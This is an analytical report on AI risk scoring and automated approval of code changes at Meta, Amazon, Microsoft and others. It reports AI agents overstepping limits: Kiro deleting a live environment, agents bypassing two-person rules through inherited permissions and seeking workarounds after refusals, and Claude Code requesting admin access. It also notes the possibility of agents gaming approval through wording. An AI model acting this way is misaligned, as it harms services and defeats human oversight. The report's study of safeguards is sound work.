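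This model could not read code, so it might flag an edit that only added comments to a file with a bad history. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tried language models instead. They took 855,282 past changes, of which 1,981 had caused a serious outage, and trained on a selection with five harmless changes for every harmful one. Each example contained the change's title, its test plan and the edited code, followed by 1 if the change had caused an outage and 0 if it hadn't. The language model learned to predict that digit, and the probability it gives to "1" for a new change is the Diff Risk Score.

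Abreu and colleagues tested the models on 181,052 later changes, 305 of them harmful. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these totals and the language model's results.

| Share of changes flagged | Harmful changes caught by the older model | Harmful changes caught by the best language model | Risk of a flagged change | Risk of any other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 1 in 110 | 1 in 760 |
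| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 1 in 140 | 1 in 930 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 1 in 340 | 1 in 2,600 |

The best language model had also learned from Meta's past code changes before this training. It beat a model more than twice its size that had learned only from code and documentation. In another part of the company, whose changes it hadn't trained on, it still caught 39% of harmful changes by flagging 10% of all changes.

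According to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), the score has helped eliminate major code freezes. During one sensitive period in 2024, engineers landed over 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". Meta did not report how many incidents occurred. At the rates in the table, even the safest half of changes would include about four harmful ones per 10,000.

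By 2026 about 20 tools at Meta used the score, including RADAR, which approves code changes without a human reading them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the score with an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of the harmful ones. The paper doesn't give the counts behind this example, and a Meta study from July 2026 still cites the older result of just over 40%. The score may have improved, or the two figures may count different incidents.

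### What flagging 10% of changes achieves

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes and 10 of them are harmful. If the score flags 10% of all changes and catches 60% of the harmful ones, it flags 1,000 changes, of which 6 are harmful and 994 are not. The other 4 harmful changes are among the 9,000 it doesn't flag.

Three standard measures describe this result. Recall is the share of harmful changes that the model flags, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are harmful, here 6 out of 1,000, or 0.6%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Here it is about 0.012.

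The score is still useful despite its poor F1. A flagged change has a 1 in 167 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 2,250 for an unflagged one, so the company can focus its reviewers on the flagged changes. In a busy week, it could also let the 9,000 unflagged changes through and hold back the 1,000 flagged ones, as Meta does.

A low score isn't enough to show that any single change is safe, though. The risk from unflagged changes is more than four times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that applies when an outage would cost $1 million and a delay would cost $100. Unflagged changes do meet the limit of 1 in 500 that applies when a staged rollout confines the damage, but flagged changes don't. Approving changes based on a low score therefore makes sense only if the rollout limits the damage.

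Flagging a harmful change also doesn't prevent the outage. At Meta, code normally goes through peer review before it lands, so most of the harmful changes in the training data had presumably got past a human reviewer. Sending a flagged change back to a human repeats a check that has often failed. Human review is also slow, averaging 10 minutes per change request in the financial institutions that *SENTRY* (2026) examines. At that pace, reviewing the 1,000 flagged changes would take about 167 hours, or 28 hours for each harmful one, assuming the reviewer recognises it.

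Relying on people to rate the risk of their own changes may be worse than using such a model. These institutions ask the person requesting a change to rate its risk in a questionnaire, and *SENTRY* reports that many major incidents came from changes rated as low risk. The requester may not know which other systems depend on the one being changed, or whether similar changes have failed before. A model with access to records of dependencies and past failures could help even if most of its warnings were false.

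### Prime Video's test of what makes a change risky

Amazon's Prime Video blocks all changes during some live events, such as American football games. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (July 2026), Kurup, Vyas and colleagues tested whether a model could pick out the risky changes from the code alone. They left out information about who wrote each change, partly for privacy and partly because new projects have little history to learn from.

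The model used 28 features in three groups:

- **Structure of the code:** the length of the files, the number of functions, and how much the code branches and nests.
- **Size of the change:** the number of lines and files added, deleted or modified.
- **Type and style:** the purpose of the change, such as fixing a bug, and any violations of coding style.

The language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 measured the first two groups and classified the purpose. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, then predicted the risk. Kurup and colleagues tested it on changes at Prime Video and on public data from 14 open-source projects, where a change counted as "harmful" if it had introduced a bug.

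| Dataset | Changes | Harmful | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Video | 2,980 | 149 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Open-source projects | 22,300 | 1,115 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Average | | | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

These results look far better than Meta's, but harmful changes were much more common in this test. They made up 5% of both datasets, compared with about 0.2% of Meta's data. Kurup and colleagues say the 5% matches Prime Video's real rate. On the Prime Video data, the model wrongly flagged about 9 of the 2,831 harmless changes. With the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would fall from 93% to about 19% if only 1 in 1,000 changes were harmful.

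The test may also have been too easy. The 149 harmful changes came from only 100 code reviews in 40 software packages, and Kurup and colleagues split the data into training and test sets at random rather than by date. Related changes could have ended up in both sets, so the model could have learned to recognise files that had caused trouble instead of general signs of risk. Meta tested its model only on changes made after those it had trained on. Kurup and colleagues leave such a test for future work. They also plan to run their model during live events before it affects any releases.

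Kurup and colleagues found that the structure of the code predicted harm better than the number of lines changed. A model given only the structural features had an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.57 for one given only the size of the change. Removing size from the full model barely affected its F1 (0.848 without size, 0.846 with it). They call this a comparison of complexity with size, but their structural features also include file length. At Meta, however, the number of lines changed was one of the best predictors. A small diff is still weak evidence of safety, which casts doubt on Cloudflare's practice of giving the lightest AI review to changes of ten lines or fewer.

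The study also tested how well language models judge risk directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the diff, its description, the measured features and six labelled examples. On the Prime Video data it found 78% of the harmful changes, almost as many as XGBoost, but about five in six of its warnings were false, and its F1 was 0.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model and newer ones may do better, but a company that relies on a general model and written instructions should still test that model on the company's past outages before trusting its judgement of risk.

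### Whether engineers can act on a score

An engineer can't tell from a risk score alone what to fix. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction Models*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this at Meta by highlighting the code with the highest attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each part of its input. They tested the method on changes that had caused outages, in which experts had marked the lines responsible.

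Two highlighted blocks of code, about a quarter of the changed lines on average, included a responsible line in 54% of cases, roughly twice the rate from picking a quarter of the lines at random. The study doesn't give the number of changes tested, but almost all its percentages are multiples of 1/26, so there may have been as few as 26.

Engineers who tried the highlighting sent 55 responses, 48 of them negative. People with complaints are more likely to respond, but these complaints were specific. The tool often highlighted test files, automatically generated code or standard phrases. Attention also doesn't show whether a line raised or lowered the score, so the tool might highlight the code that made a change look safe. An engineer would learn little from the highlighting about why the model had passed a change.

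*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, published in July 2026, provides better evidence that a warning changes how people review. It reports a randomised trial on more than 15,000 of Meta's riskiest code changes. In one group, the system added a recommended reviewer and warned people who tried to go ahead without approval from a suitable one. They could bypass the warning by giving a reason. These changes received more comments and revisions, and the share whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.6%. Reviewing time increased by only 0.45%.

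A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a safer change. Meta's review tool advises authors to write fuller test plans, and the plan is part of the language model's input. An author could lower the score by describing more tests without running better ones. *Learning from Change* (2026), a study of risk models in a regulated IT organisation, found that the written description of a change influenced the predictions most. If an AI agent wrote both the change and the description, it could learn which wording gets approved, even if nobody intended this. The approver should get test results directly from the testing system.

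### How Microsoft's Gandalf decided whether a rollout should continue

Detection avoids some of these problems because it relies on what the system does rather than what the author wrote. But it is hard to tell which change, if any, caused a fault. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft did this in its Azure cloud service, where more than 300 deployments took place every day and machines also failed for unrelated reasons.

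1. Gandalf groups similar error messages and predicts from the previous 30 days how often each kind should occur. It investigates if the actual number is more than four standard deviations from the prediction.
2. It looks for an update that could be responsible. Faults soon after an update count against it, and faults that were already occurring count in its favour. Gandalf also checks how many of the faulty machines had received the update. If 45 of 50 had, the update remains a suspect. If only 10 had, Gandalf dismisses it.
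3. It estimates the damage from the number of machines, clusters and customers affected, using a classifier trained on past cases that engineers had judged. If the damage is serious enough, Gandalf stops the rollout and sends the evidence to the responsible team.

A fast version of this analysis covers the hour before and after each update and produces a decision in about 5 minutes. A slower version covers 30 days and takes about 3 hours.

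In 2018 Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on Azure's host machines, with a precision of 92.4%. Li and colleagues report a recall of 100% because no bad update caused a high-impact outage, but Gandalf may still have missed smaller problems.

The Gandalf paper reports a recall of 99.8% for updates to Azure's control plane, which doesn't match its own counts. Gandalf raised 39 alerts across more than 1,200 deployments. Two were false alarms, and it missed 2 real problems, so it caught 37 of 39 harmful updates, or about 95%. The 99.8% is close to the share of approved deployments that were harmless (about 1,159 of 1,161). An approver can easily score well on that measure because most changes are harmless. If Gandalf had approved every deployment, it would have been right about 97% of the time.

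People could overrule Gandalf, and in one case they were wrong to. When it stopped an update at an early test stage, the responsible team said from experience that the faults were unrelated to the update, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. The override applied only to that stage, so Gandalf kept monitoring the rollout and stopped the update again at the next one. The team then investigated properly and found that the update had caused the faults. Engineers had a fix in place by the time customers in the test regions reported problems.

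### Meta's newer health checks

The newest comparable system is Meta's Service Health Checker. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that every code and configuration change must pass it to enter production. Each check specifies a measurement, its limit and the rollout stages at which the check runs. The best checks compare machines that have the change with similar ones that don't, so an evening rise in traffic doesn't look like a fault. If a check fails, most pipelines roll the change back, and some pause it and call an engineer. The system also runs the checks for other services that the change might affect.

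KL and colleagues found that false alarms did harm beyond the delays they caused. Engineers stopped investigating checks that often failed when nothing was wrong, and sometimes wanted to delete them. Checks also became less accurate as the services around them changed. In one year Meta cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, and two senior engineers who reviewed 500 failed checks largely confirmed the new figure.

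Loosening every check would also reduce false alarms, and KL and colleagues don't report how many harmful changes the system misses. To guard against misses, they let engineers test a new check on 30 days of past data, including known incidents, to see what it would have caught. Most teams never altered their service's default checks, so Meta gained more from improving those than from helping teams write their own.

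### Harms that monitoring misses

Monitoring needs time and a group of unchanged machines for comparison, and a change that reaches every machine at once leaves neither. This happened at Google Cloud and Cloudflare in 2025, when data changes skipped staged rollout. One Cloudflare setting reached the company's whole network in a minute, while Gandalf's fast analysis took about five minutes. KL and colleagues also cite the update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

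A few changes can do harm before release. *FIRE* (2026) deals with experiments that connect a proposed change to live systems while the change is still under review. Such a change could affect real users by overloading a database that other services share.

Detection systems can also miss delayed damage. If a faulty program uses up 1% of a machine's memory every hour, the machine runs out after about four days, and a one-hour check will probably not detect the problem. Gandalf's longer analysis once caught an update that crashed machines one to three days later. But the defect behind Microsoft's outage of November 2026 had been in production for more than three months, far longer than a 30-day window.

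Data loss may go unnoticed until somebody needs the data. In one Azure case, a faulty update deleted an important folder, but nothing failed until a customer's own update tried to use it. Gandalf then identified the customer's update as the cause. Even if monitoring finds the faulty update, rolling it back restores the old program but not the deleted files. For changes that could delete data, an approver needs to know before release that a working backup exists.

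Prediction could in principle help with all these harms because it happens before release. But Meta's randomised trial excluded configuration changes, which are the kind that most often reach everything at once. In 2025 Meta also described its models for configuration changes as less developed than its models for code.

This limits how much safety a company gains from combining the two methods. If monitoring stops 90% of the 4 harmful changes that the risk score missed in the example above, an average of 0.4 remain, or one in every 25,000 changes. If one of the 4 is a deletion or an instant global change that monitoring can't stop in time, an average of 1.3 remain, or about one in every 7,700 changes, and that one change accounts for most of the risk.

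## Meta's RADAR, which approves code changes without a human reader

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) uses a risk score to find code changes safe enough to skip human review. Meta originally developed the score to hold back dangerous changes.

Meta's engineers built RADAR because AI tools were producing code faster than people could read it. In one year, the amount of code in the average diff that a person landed (merged into the company's shared code) grew by 105.9%. The number of diffs per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for over 80% of the growth. Together, these increases amount to about three times as much code per developer (2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1). Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell.

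### How an AI-written diff gets through

Suppose an AI agent deletes a function that no program seems to use any more. The agent works in a Meta system called RACER and follows a runbook, a set of instructions for one kind of routine task. Its diff goes to a human reviewer if it fails any of the checks below.

1. RADAR checks where the diff came from. Meta admits a runbook only if its earlier changes landed safely, rarely needed reverting and caused no controversy. The runbook also needs a clean record over the past 60 days, and it has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 diffs.
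2. Fixed rules exclude some diffs outright. The diff can't touch open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, or code that needs extra reviewers. RADAR also refuses drafts, diffs that someone has already rejected, and diffs that contain certain phrases or touch listed files, including some configuration files. It considers only the latest version of a diff.
3. The risk score must be low enough. In one part of the company, a diff from a runbook with an established safety record must be among the safest 50%. For other runbooks and AI tools, it must be among the safest 20%.
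4. A language model reads the code. It looks for signs of safety, such as the removal of unused code, and for signs of risk, such as a change to business logic that needs human judgement. If the diff alters what the program does, the model also assesses whether the new behaviour is correct. To approve the diff, it must find no sign of risk and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 in every part.
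5. Automatic tests and other fixed checks must give acceptable results.
6. RADAR waits before landing the diff. Meta can adjust the length of this delay, and a human can still reject the diff until it ends. If nobody does, the diff lands.

The confidence score of 8 out of 10 works only as a cut-off, which is useful if diffs the model rates 8 or higher cause fewer incidents than those it rates lower. It can't be a literal probability, because a 20% chance of being wrong would be 2,000 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 for a change that could cause a $1 million outage. The model may also miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the diff.

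The delay mostly helps people who already have a reason to look at a particular diff, such as an engineer who knows that an old script still calls the "unused" function. It isn't a second review, because RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 diffs in a day, and reading them at one minute each would take about 417 hours.

Each organisation within Meta can set its own limits. Meta's engineers write that one organisation effectively bypasses the risk score for automated diffs and relies on the language model, but elsewhere they seem to say that the 50% and 20% limits apply to it. If it does bypass the score, a mistake by the language model is more likely to get through there.

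### Different rules for fixed programs, AI tools and people

Some automated edits involve no AI, such as when a fixed program renames a function in thousands of files. Once a person has approved the program, Meta can let all its diffs land without scoring them or having a model read them. This resembles ITIL's standard change. Skipping these checks is reasonable because an engineer can read the program and know what it will do, which isn't possible with an AI agent.

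| | Fixed program | AI tool editing many files | AI agent with a runbook | Human author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Meta checks in advance | The program | The tool's configuration | The runbook and its 60-day record | The author's role and on-call team |
| Risk score required | None | Safest 20% in one organisation | Safest 20% or 50% in one organisation | Safest 5% by default |
| Language model reads each diff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
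| Daily limit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Where a person can step in | When approving the program | During the delay | During the delay | The author can ask for a human review |

When a human writes a diff, RADAR first decides whether it can land immediately and have its human review afterwards. If so, RADAR applies stricter criteria to decide whether the diff needs a human review at all. Authors can still choose to wait for a reviewer. They must belong to an on-call team, and software interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days.

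People face a tighter risk limit than AI tools because the tools do narrow, repetitive jobs that Meta has checked in advance, while a person might change anything. The "human" path also includes a lot of AI-written code, since much of the recent growth came from diffs that people landed with AI help. RADAR's developers acknowledge that this makes the two categories less distinct.

### What Meta reported

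RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed diffs one-third as often as other diffs, and production incidents were one-fiftieth as common among them. Statistical tests showed that chance could not plausibly explain either difference.

Meta's engineers gave these results as ratios, but the number of incidents can be estimated. According to Liu and colleagues, about two in every thousand diffs at Meta cause an outage. If that is the rate for diffs outside RADAR, the rate for RADAR diffs is one-fiftieth of it, or 1 in 25,000. That would be about 21 incidents among the 535,290 diffs, compared with about 1,070 for the same number of ordinary diffs.

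This calculation, like Meta's, divides the incidents by the diffs RADAR reviewed, but a diff can't cause an incident in production unless it lands. If all 21 incidents came from the 331,720 diffs that RADAR landed, the rate was about 1 in 15,500, which is one thirty-first of the rate for other diffs. The revert rate, calculated the same way, was about half the usual rate. RADAR's own record is better than this if some of the other diffs it reviewed landed after human review and caused some of the incidents.

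Even a rate of 1 in 15,500 would be below the limit of 1 in 10,000, so on this estimate Meta has good reason to let these changes through. The estimate depends on "production incident" meaning roughly the same as "outage", which is uncertain.

The revert figure is less impressive than the incident figure, possibly because the risk score was trained to recognise serious outages and may be worse at detecting smaller faults that still lead engineers to revert a change. Engineers also revert some changes as a precaution.

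### Why this doesn't show that RADAR beats human reviewers

*RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the incident rate for RADAR-approved changes as one-fiftieth "that of human-reviewed code". RADAR handles changes that Meta has selected for being safe, while people review the difficult ones, so the difference doesn't mean that people are fifty times worse at reviewing.

In the test by Abreu and colleagues, the half of changes with the safest scores contained only 11.5% of the harmful ones. If a company approved that half without reading any of it, selection by score alone would result in about one-eighth as many incidents there as in the other half.

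Going from one-eighth to one-fiftieth takes a further factor of about six. Some of it could come from the language model catching harmful diffs. But it could also come from the fixed exclusions, or from the fact that removing unused code and adding tests rarely break anything, whoever reviews them. The published results don't separate these effects.

A randomised trial could test whether human review would reduce incidents. Meta could take diffs that RADAR is ready to land, send a random half to human reviewers and count the incidents in each group. If RADAR's incident rate is 1 in 15,500 diffs and human review would halve it, the trial would need about 1.5 million diffs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies make that many changes, but Meta could finish in about three months at RADAR's peak pace. Meta has already run randomised trials on code review, including the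 one by Paraspatki and colleagues on its riskiest diffs.

RADAR's developers acknowledge most of these problems. They write that the diffs weren't randomly assigned, that the comparison can't show cause and effect, and that reverts and incidents don't capture every kind of harm.

They also report that experts examined every incident and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is the best evidence that skipping human review did no harm. Faults usually look more obvious in hindsight, so one would expect the experts to overestimate what a reviewer would have caught. But if there were about 21 incidents and a reviewer typically catches one in ten, there would still be an 11% chance that a reviewer would have caught none of them.

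A reviewer can also prevent harm without finding the fault. In the trial by Paraspatki and colleagues, authors abandoned 13% more diffs with the extra reviewer and the warning, but reviewers did not reject significantly more. Some authors apparently reconsidered once they knew that someone would look closely. This effect is probably weaker for the simple changes that RADAR approves, but the experts could not have detected it by examining the incidents.

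### Incidents across the company

A low incident rate per diff doesn't necessarily mean a service is more reliable. If AI tools produce thousands of small, harmless edits, the rate falls even if the number of incidents stays the same.

In August 2026 a Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, described internal data suggesting that AI agents weren't delivering the productivity gains Meta had hoped for. According to the Reuters figures listed in Cornelißen's *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (2026), code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% from the previous year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by only 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and the time employees spent fixing them rose by 70%.

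These figures don't contradict RADAR's results. *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* (Tina, 2026), a Chinese account of the investigation, links the rise in incidents to agents that carried out large-scale destructive operations that people would almost never attempt. An agent that runs such an operation directly may never submit a diff, so RADAR would have had nothing to review. A company can therefore review its code changes well and still have more incidents if its agents can act in other ways.

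### The relaxed threshold and the impossible reduction

Meta relaxed RADAR's limit from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs. Its developers concluded that the change let more diffs through without making production less safe, but they reported no statistical test. Their safety figures also combine all 535,290 diffs from before and after the change, so the average could hide a rise in incidents.

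For example, suppose RADAR reviewed 400,000 diffs under the old limit, of which 8 caused incidents, and 135,000 under the new limit, of which 13 did. The incident rate would have risen from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 10,000, but the average over both periods would still be about 1 in 25,000, the estimate above. Separate rates for the two periods would show whether the rate rose. Even then, RADAR's developers point out that other changes to its rules and models at around the same time could have affected the result.

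Meta's engineers also report that RADAR reduces the median time from publishing a diff to closing it by "over 330%". That is impossible, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times as fast, or a reduction of about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed diffs take 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%.

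Either reading is plausible, because other companies report similar savings. Phamous and colleagues report that average merge time at Vercel fell by 62%, from 29 hours to 10.9. But some of RADAR's advantage must come from handling simpler changes, which people would also have reviewed faster than average.

Skipping human review also means fewer engineers learn about each other's code. RADAR's developers found the trade-off favourable so far, because the changes RADAR reviews differ from those people typically review. They warn that this could change as RADAR takes on more.

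### How much a clean record proves

A runbook may go 60 days without an incident because it is safe or just by chance. The more changes it made in that time, the stronger the evidence that it is safe.

Suppose each change has the same chance p of causing an incident, and the changes are independent. The chance of n changes in a row without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest plausible value of p is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

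(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 100 clean changes, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

| Changes without an incident | Highest plausible incident rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 600 (10 a day for 60 days) | 1 in 200 |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 120,000 (2,000 a day for 60 days) | 1 in 40,000 |

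A rule that counts days therefore treats very different amounts of evidence as equal. At the lowest daily limit, a runbook makes too few changes in 60 days to establish that it is even as safe as the average Meta diff, which causes an outage about once in 500 changes. A runbook at the highest limit makes enough changes that a clean record could establish that it is far safer. A better rule would require a minimum number of clean changes, with a higher minimum where an incident would do more damage.

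Bad runbooks can also go unnoticed when records are short. If a runbook causes an incident in 1% of its changes, five times the average rate, it still has a 37% chance of making 100 changes without an incident. A company that tries many runbooks and keeps those with clean records will keep some bad ones by chance.

The same arithmetic applies to other companies' claims. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that AI approved 500 pull requests at the software company Customer.io with no production incidents. The true incident rate could still be as high as 1 in 167. If Customer.io's changes were as risky as Meta's average diff, there would have been a 37% chance of no incidents in 500 changes. Vercel's agent merges 58% of about 400 pull requests a week, or about 232. It would need about two and a half years without an incident to show that its incident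 rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The 3/n rule can be too pessimistic because it uses only the record. Before a runbook has made any changes, engineers have good reason to expect few incidents from it if it only deletes code that no program can reach. RADAR also checks each diff separately, so even if a runbook's clean record is due to luck, its diffs must still pass the score and language model checks.

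But the rule can also be too optimistic. A runbook's changes are often nearly identical, so 1,000 of them may provide only a few independent tests. If Meta replaces the model that follows the runbook, the old record is weaker evidence about the new model. And 60 days is too short to reveal some latent defects, such as the months-old one behind Microsoft's outage in November 2026.

### Other code, configuration and networks

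Other projects have begun to copy RADAR. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models, now has an AI reviewer called GreenLight that can approve changes from the project's own maintainers. When PyTorch (2026) announced the plan in May, it said that the system depends on trusting a change's author, so GreenLight would approve changes only from maintainers who already had approval rights over the files being changed.

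That restriction makes sense, because RADAR's results at Meta don't directly apply to PyTorch. RADAR excludes open-source code, and Meta has extensive automatic testing and releases changes gradually. Its developers warn that the results may differ where tests are less reliable or changes are larger.

The results are an even weaker guide to configuration changes. Meta says code changes cause more of its production incidents than any other type of change, but configuration changes also cause a large share. RADAR's score applies to code, and its rules exclude some configuration files. Configuration changes may also skip staged rollout, as happened at Cloudflare in 2025.

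Code review can shift risk into configuration. At Meta, authors can clear a high-risk warning on a code change by adding a way to roll it back safely, such as a switch that controls the new code. An approver can reasonably let the change through because it is harmless while the switch is off. The danger comes when somebody turns the switch on, which a code reviewer may never see.

Some companies already use AI to review changes of this kind. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes specialised AI reviewers for database migrations and for infrastructure code, the files that define servers and networks. Each reviewer must consider what users would lose if the change were wrong in production. That is a better question than whether the code looks right, but answering it may require information about the live system that isn't in the files.

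The evidence is thinnest for network changes. Meta's description of its risk models covers code and configuration but doesn't mention network operations. The change that disconnected Facebook's data centres in 2021 began as a maintenance command, so there may have been no diff to review. Mistakes on the network also cost much more. For an outage as expensive as Facebook's, the limit is about one in 600,000 operations. By the 3/n rule, an approver would need 1.8 million operations without such an outage to show that it met the limit, which would take almost two years on a backbone with a million operations a year.

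## Amazon's incidents with AI tools and the return of human sign-off

RADAR reviews only changes submitted to it. An AI agent using an engineer's access can sometimes change production directly, and this seems to have happened at AWS in December 2025. In March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, the company reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing such a rule.

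### The Kiro incident of December 2025

Kiro is a coding tool that AWS launched in July 2025. It can work as an agent, running commands as well as writing code. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report, cites four people familiar with a mid-December incident, who said engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use to look at their AWS costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours.

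In a public rebuttal, Amazon said the service was AWS Cost Explorer and blamed a misconfigured role, meaning a named set of permissions that a person or program can use. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with a person working by hand.

| Point | Rosner-Uddin's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A cost-tracking system | Agrees, and adds that it failed in only one region, in mainland China |
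| Role of AI | Kiro chose and made the change | A "coincidence" that AI tools were involved |
| The deletion | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | Not mentioned in its rebuttal |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent work without intervention or a second approval | An engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Another incident with an AI tool | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer | Yes, but not within AWS |

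Amazon accepts that there was a second incident but disputes that it happened in AWS. It first told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The excess permissions were an existing flaw, and the agent's decision to delete the environment triggered it. As Amazon says, a person with the same role could have done this by hand, but few engineers would choose to repair a live service by deleting it, so the same permissions may be more dangerous when an agent holds them. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

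Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, has since described agents behaving in much this way, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. In his example, an agent that has to upgrade a database becomes fixated on deleting and recreating it. If the agent is told only that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing.

### How an agent with inherited permissions avoids a two-person rule

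Amazon employees told Rosner-Uddin that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. They also said that neither incident involved a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally have required. Amazon hasn't published the details, but an agent could get past such a rule like this:

1. An engineer has a role that can delete parts of production. Colleagues expect the engineer to ask somebody first, but the role works whether or not anybody has agreed.
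2. The engineer asks an agent to fix a fault, and the agent runs with the engineer's role.
3. The agent issues a command to delete the environment. The access system checks whether the role allows deletion, finds that it does, and carries out the command.
4. The log records that the engineer deleted the environment.

In this case the two-person rule is only a custom, so it works only when people remember to ask for a second approval. If the software required that approval, the agent would have to wait for it, however broad the engineer's permissions were.

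Kiro's own safeguard wouldn't satisfy a two-person rule either. By default, it requests authorisation from the engineer running it before it acts, so that engineer would be approving their own agent's work. GitHub avoids this by not counting the approval of whoever asked Copilot to write a change. It is also unclear why the authorisation prompt didn't stop the deletion. The engineer may have turned it off or approved the command. Amazon's explanation about broad permissions covers only what the engineer was able to do.

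AWS responded by making peer review mandatory for "production access". This could mean that a colleague must approve each action, or only the access itself. If only the access needs approval, an agent that gets it can do anything the role allows.

Agents at Amazon now have their own identities, so logs show when an agent acted on behalf of a particular person. Separate identities also let the company give an agent fewer permissions than the engineer has. According to The Next Web, Amazon combines fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task. Brandwine also recommends telling an agent why it may not do something, and says this has worked much better than a bare refusal. That is useful advice, but a ban the agent cannot get around is safer, because the agent might ignore an explanation.

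Agents can also request too much access. At Anthropic, someone asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

### The retail outages of March 2026

On 5 March 2026 Amazon's shopping site and app broke down for almost six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that this was one of four high-severity incidents in a week. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, asked staff to attend the next weekly operations meeting, which is normally optional.

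The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for that meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the common factors. It also listed new uses of AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards. According to the newspaper, which saw both versions, somebody removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, perhaps because they found it wrong or embarrassing.

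Amazon then published a correction saying that only one of the incidents discussed had involved AI tools, and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with this description. It also acknowledged that its systems had let the engineer's mistake do more damage than they should have.

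Most of Amazon's correction could be accurate without contradicting the note. Amazon was describing outages within about a week, while the note was about a trend that, according to Roytburg, went back to the third quarter of 2025. "AI-assisted changes" could also include changes an engineer typed by hand on an AI tool's advice, which Amazon wouldn't count as AI-written code.

### Whether Amazon introduced sign-off, and whether it lasted

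According to the Financial Times, Treadwell also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers do not need such sign-off, and its correction also denied any new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

Treadwell may have announced a rule that Amazon then dropped or narrowed. Or Amazon may have tightened approval for everyone, without a rule specific to AI. Two other reports fit the second explanation. According to CNBC documents that Roytburg cites, Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary tightening across the retail business.

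A rule that covered only AI-assisted changes would be hard to enforce. When an engineer asks an AI tool for advice and then makes the change by hand, nothing in the diff shows that AI was involved. The one March incident that Amazon links to AI apparently happened this way.

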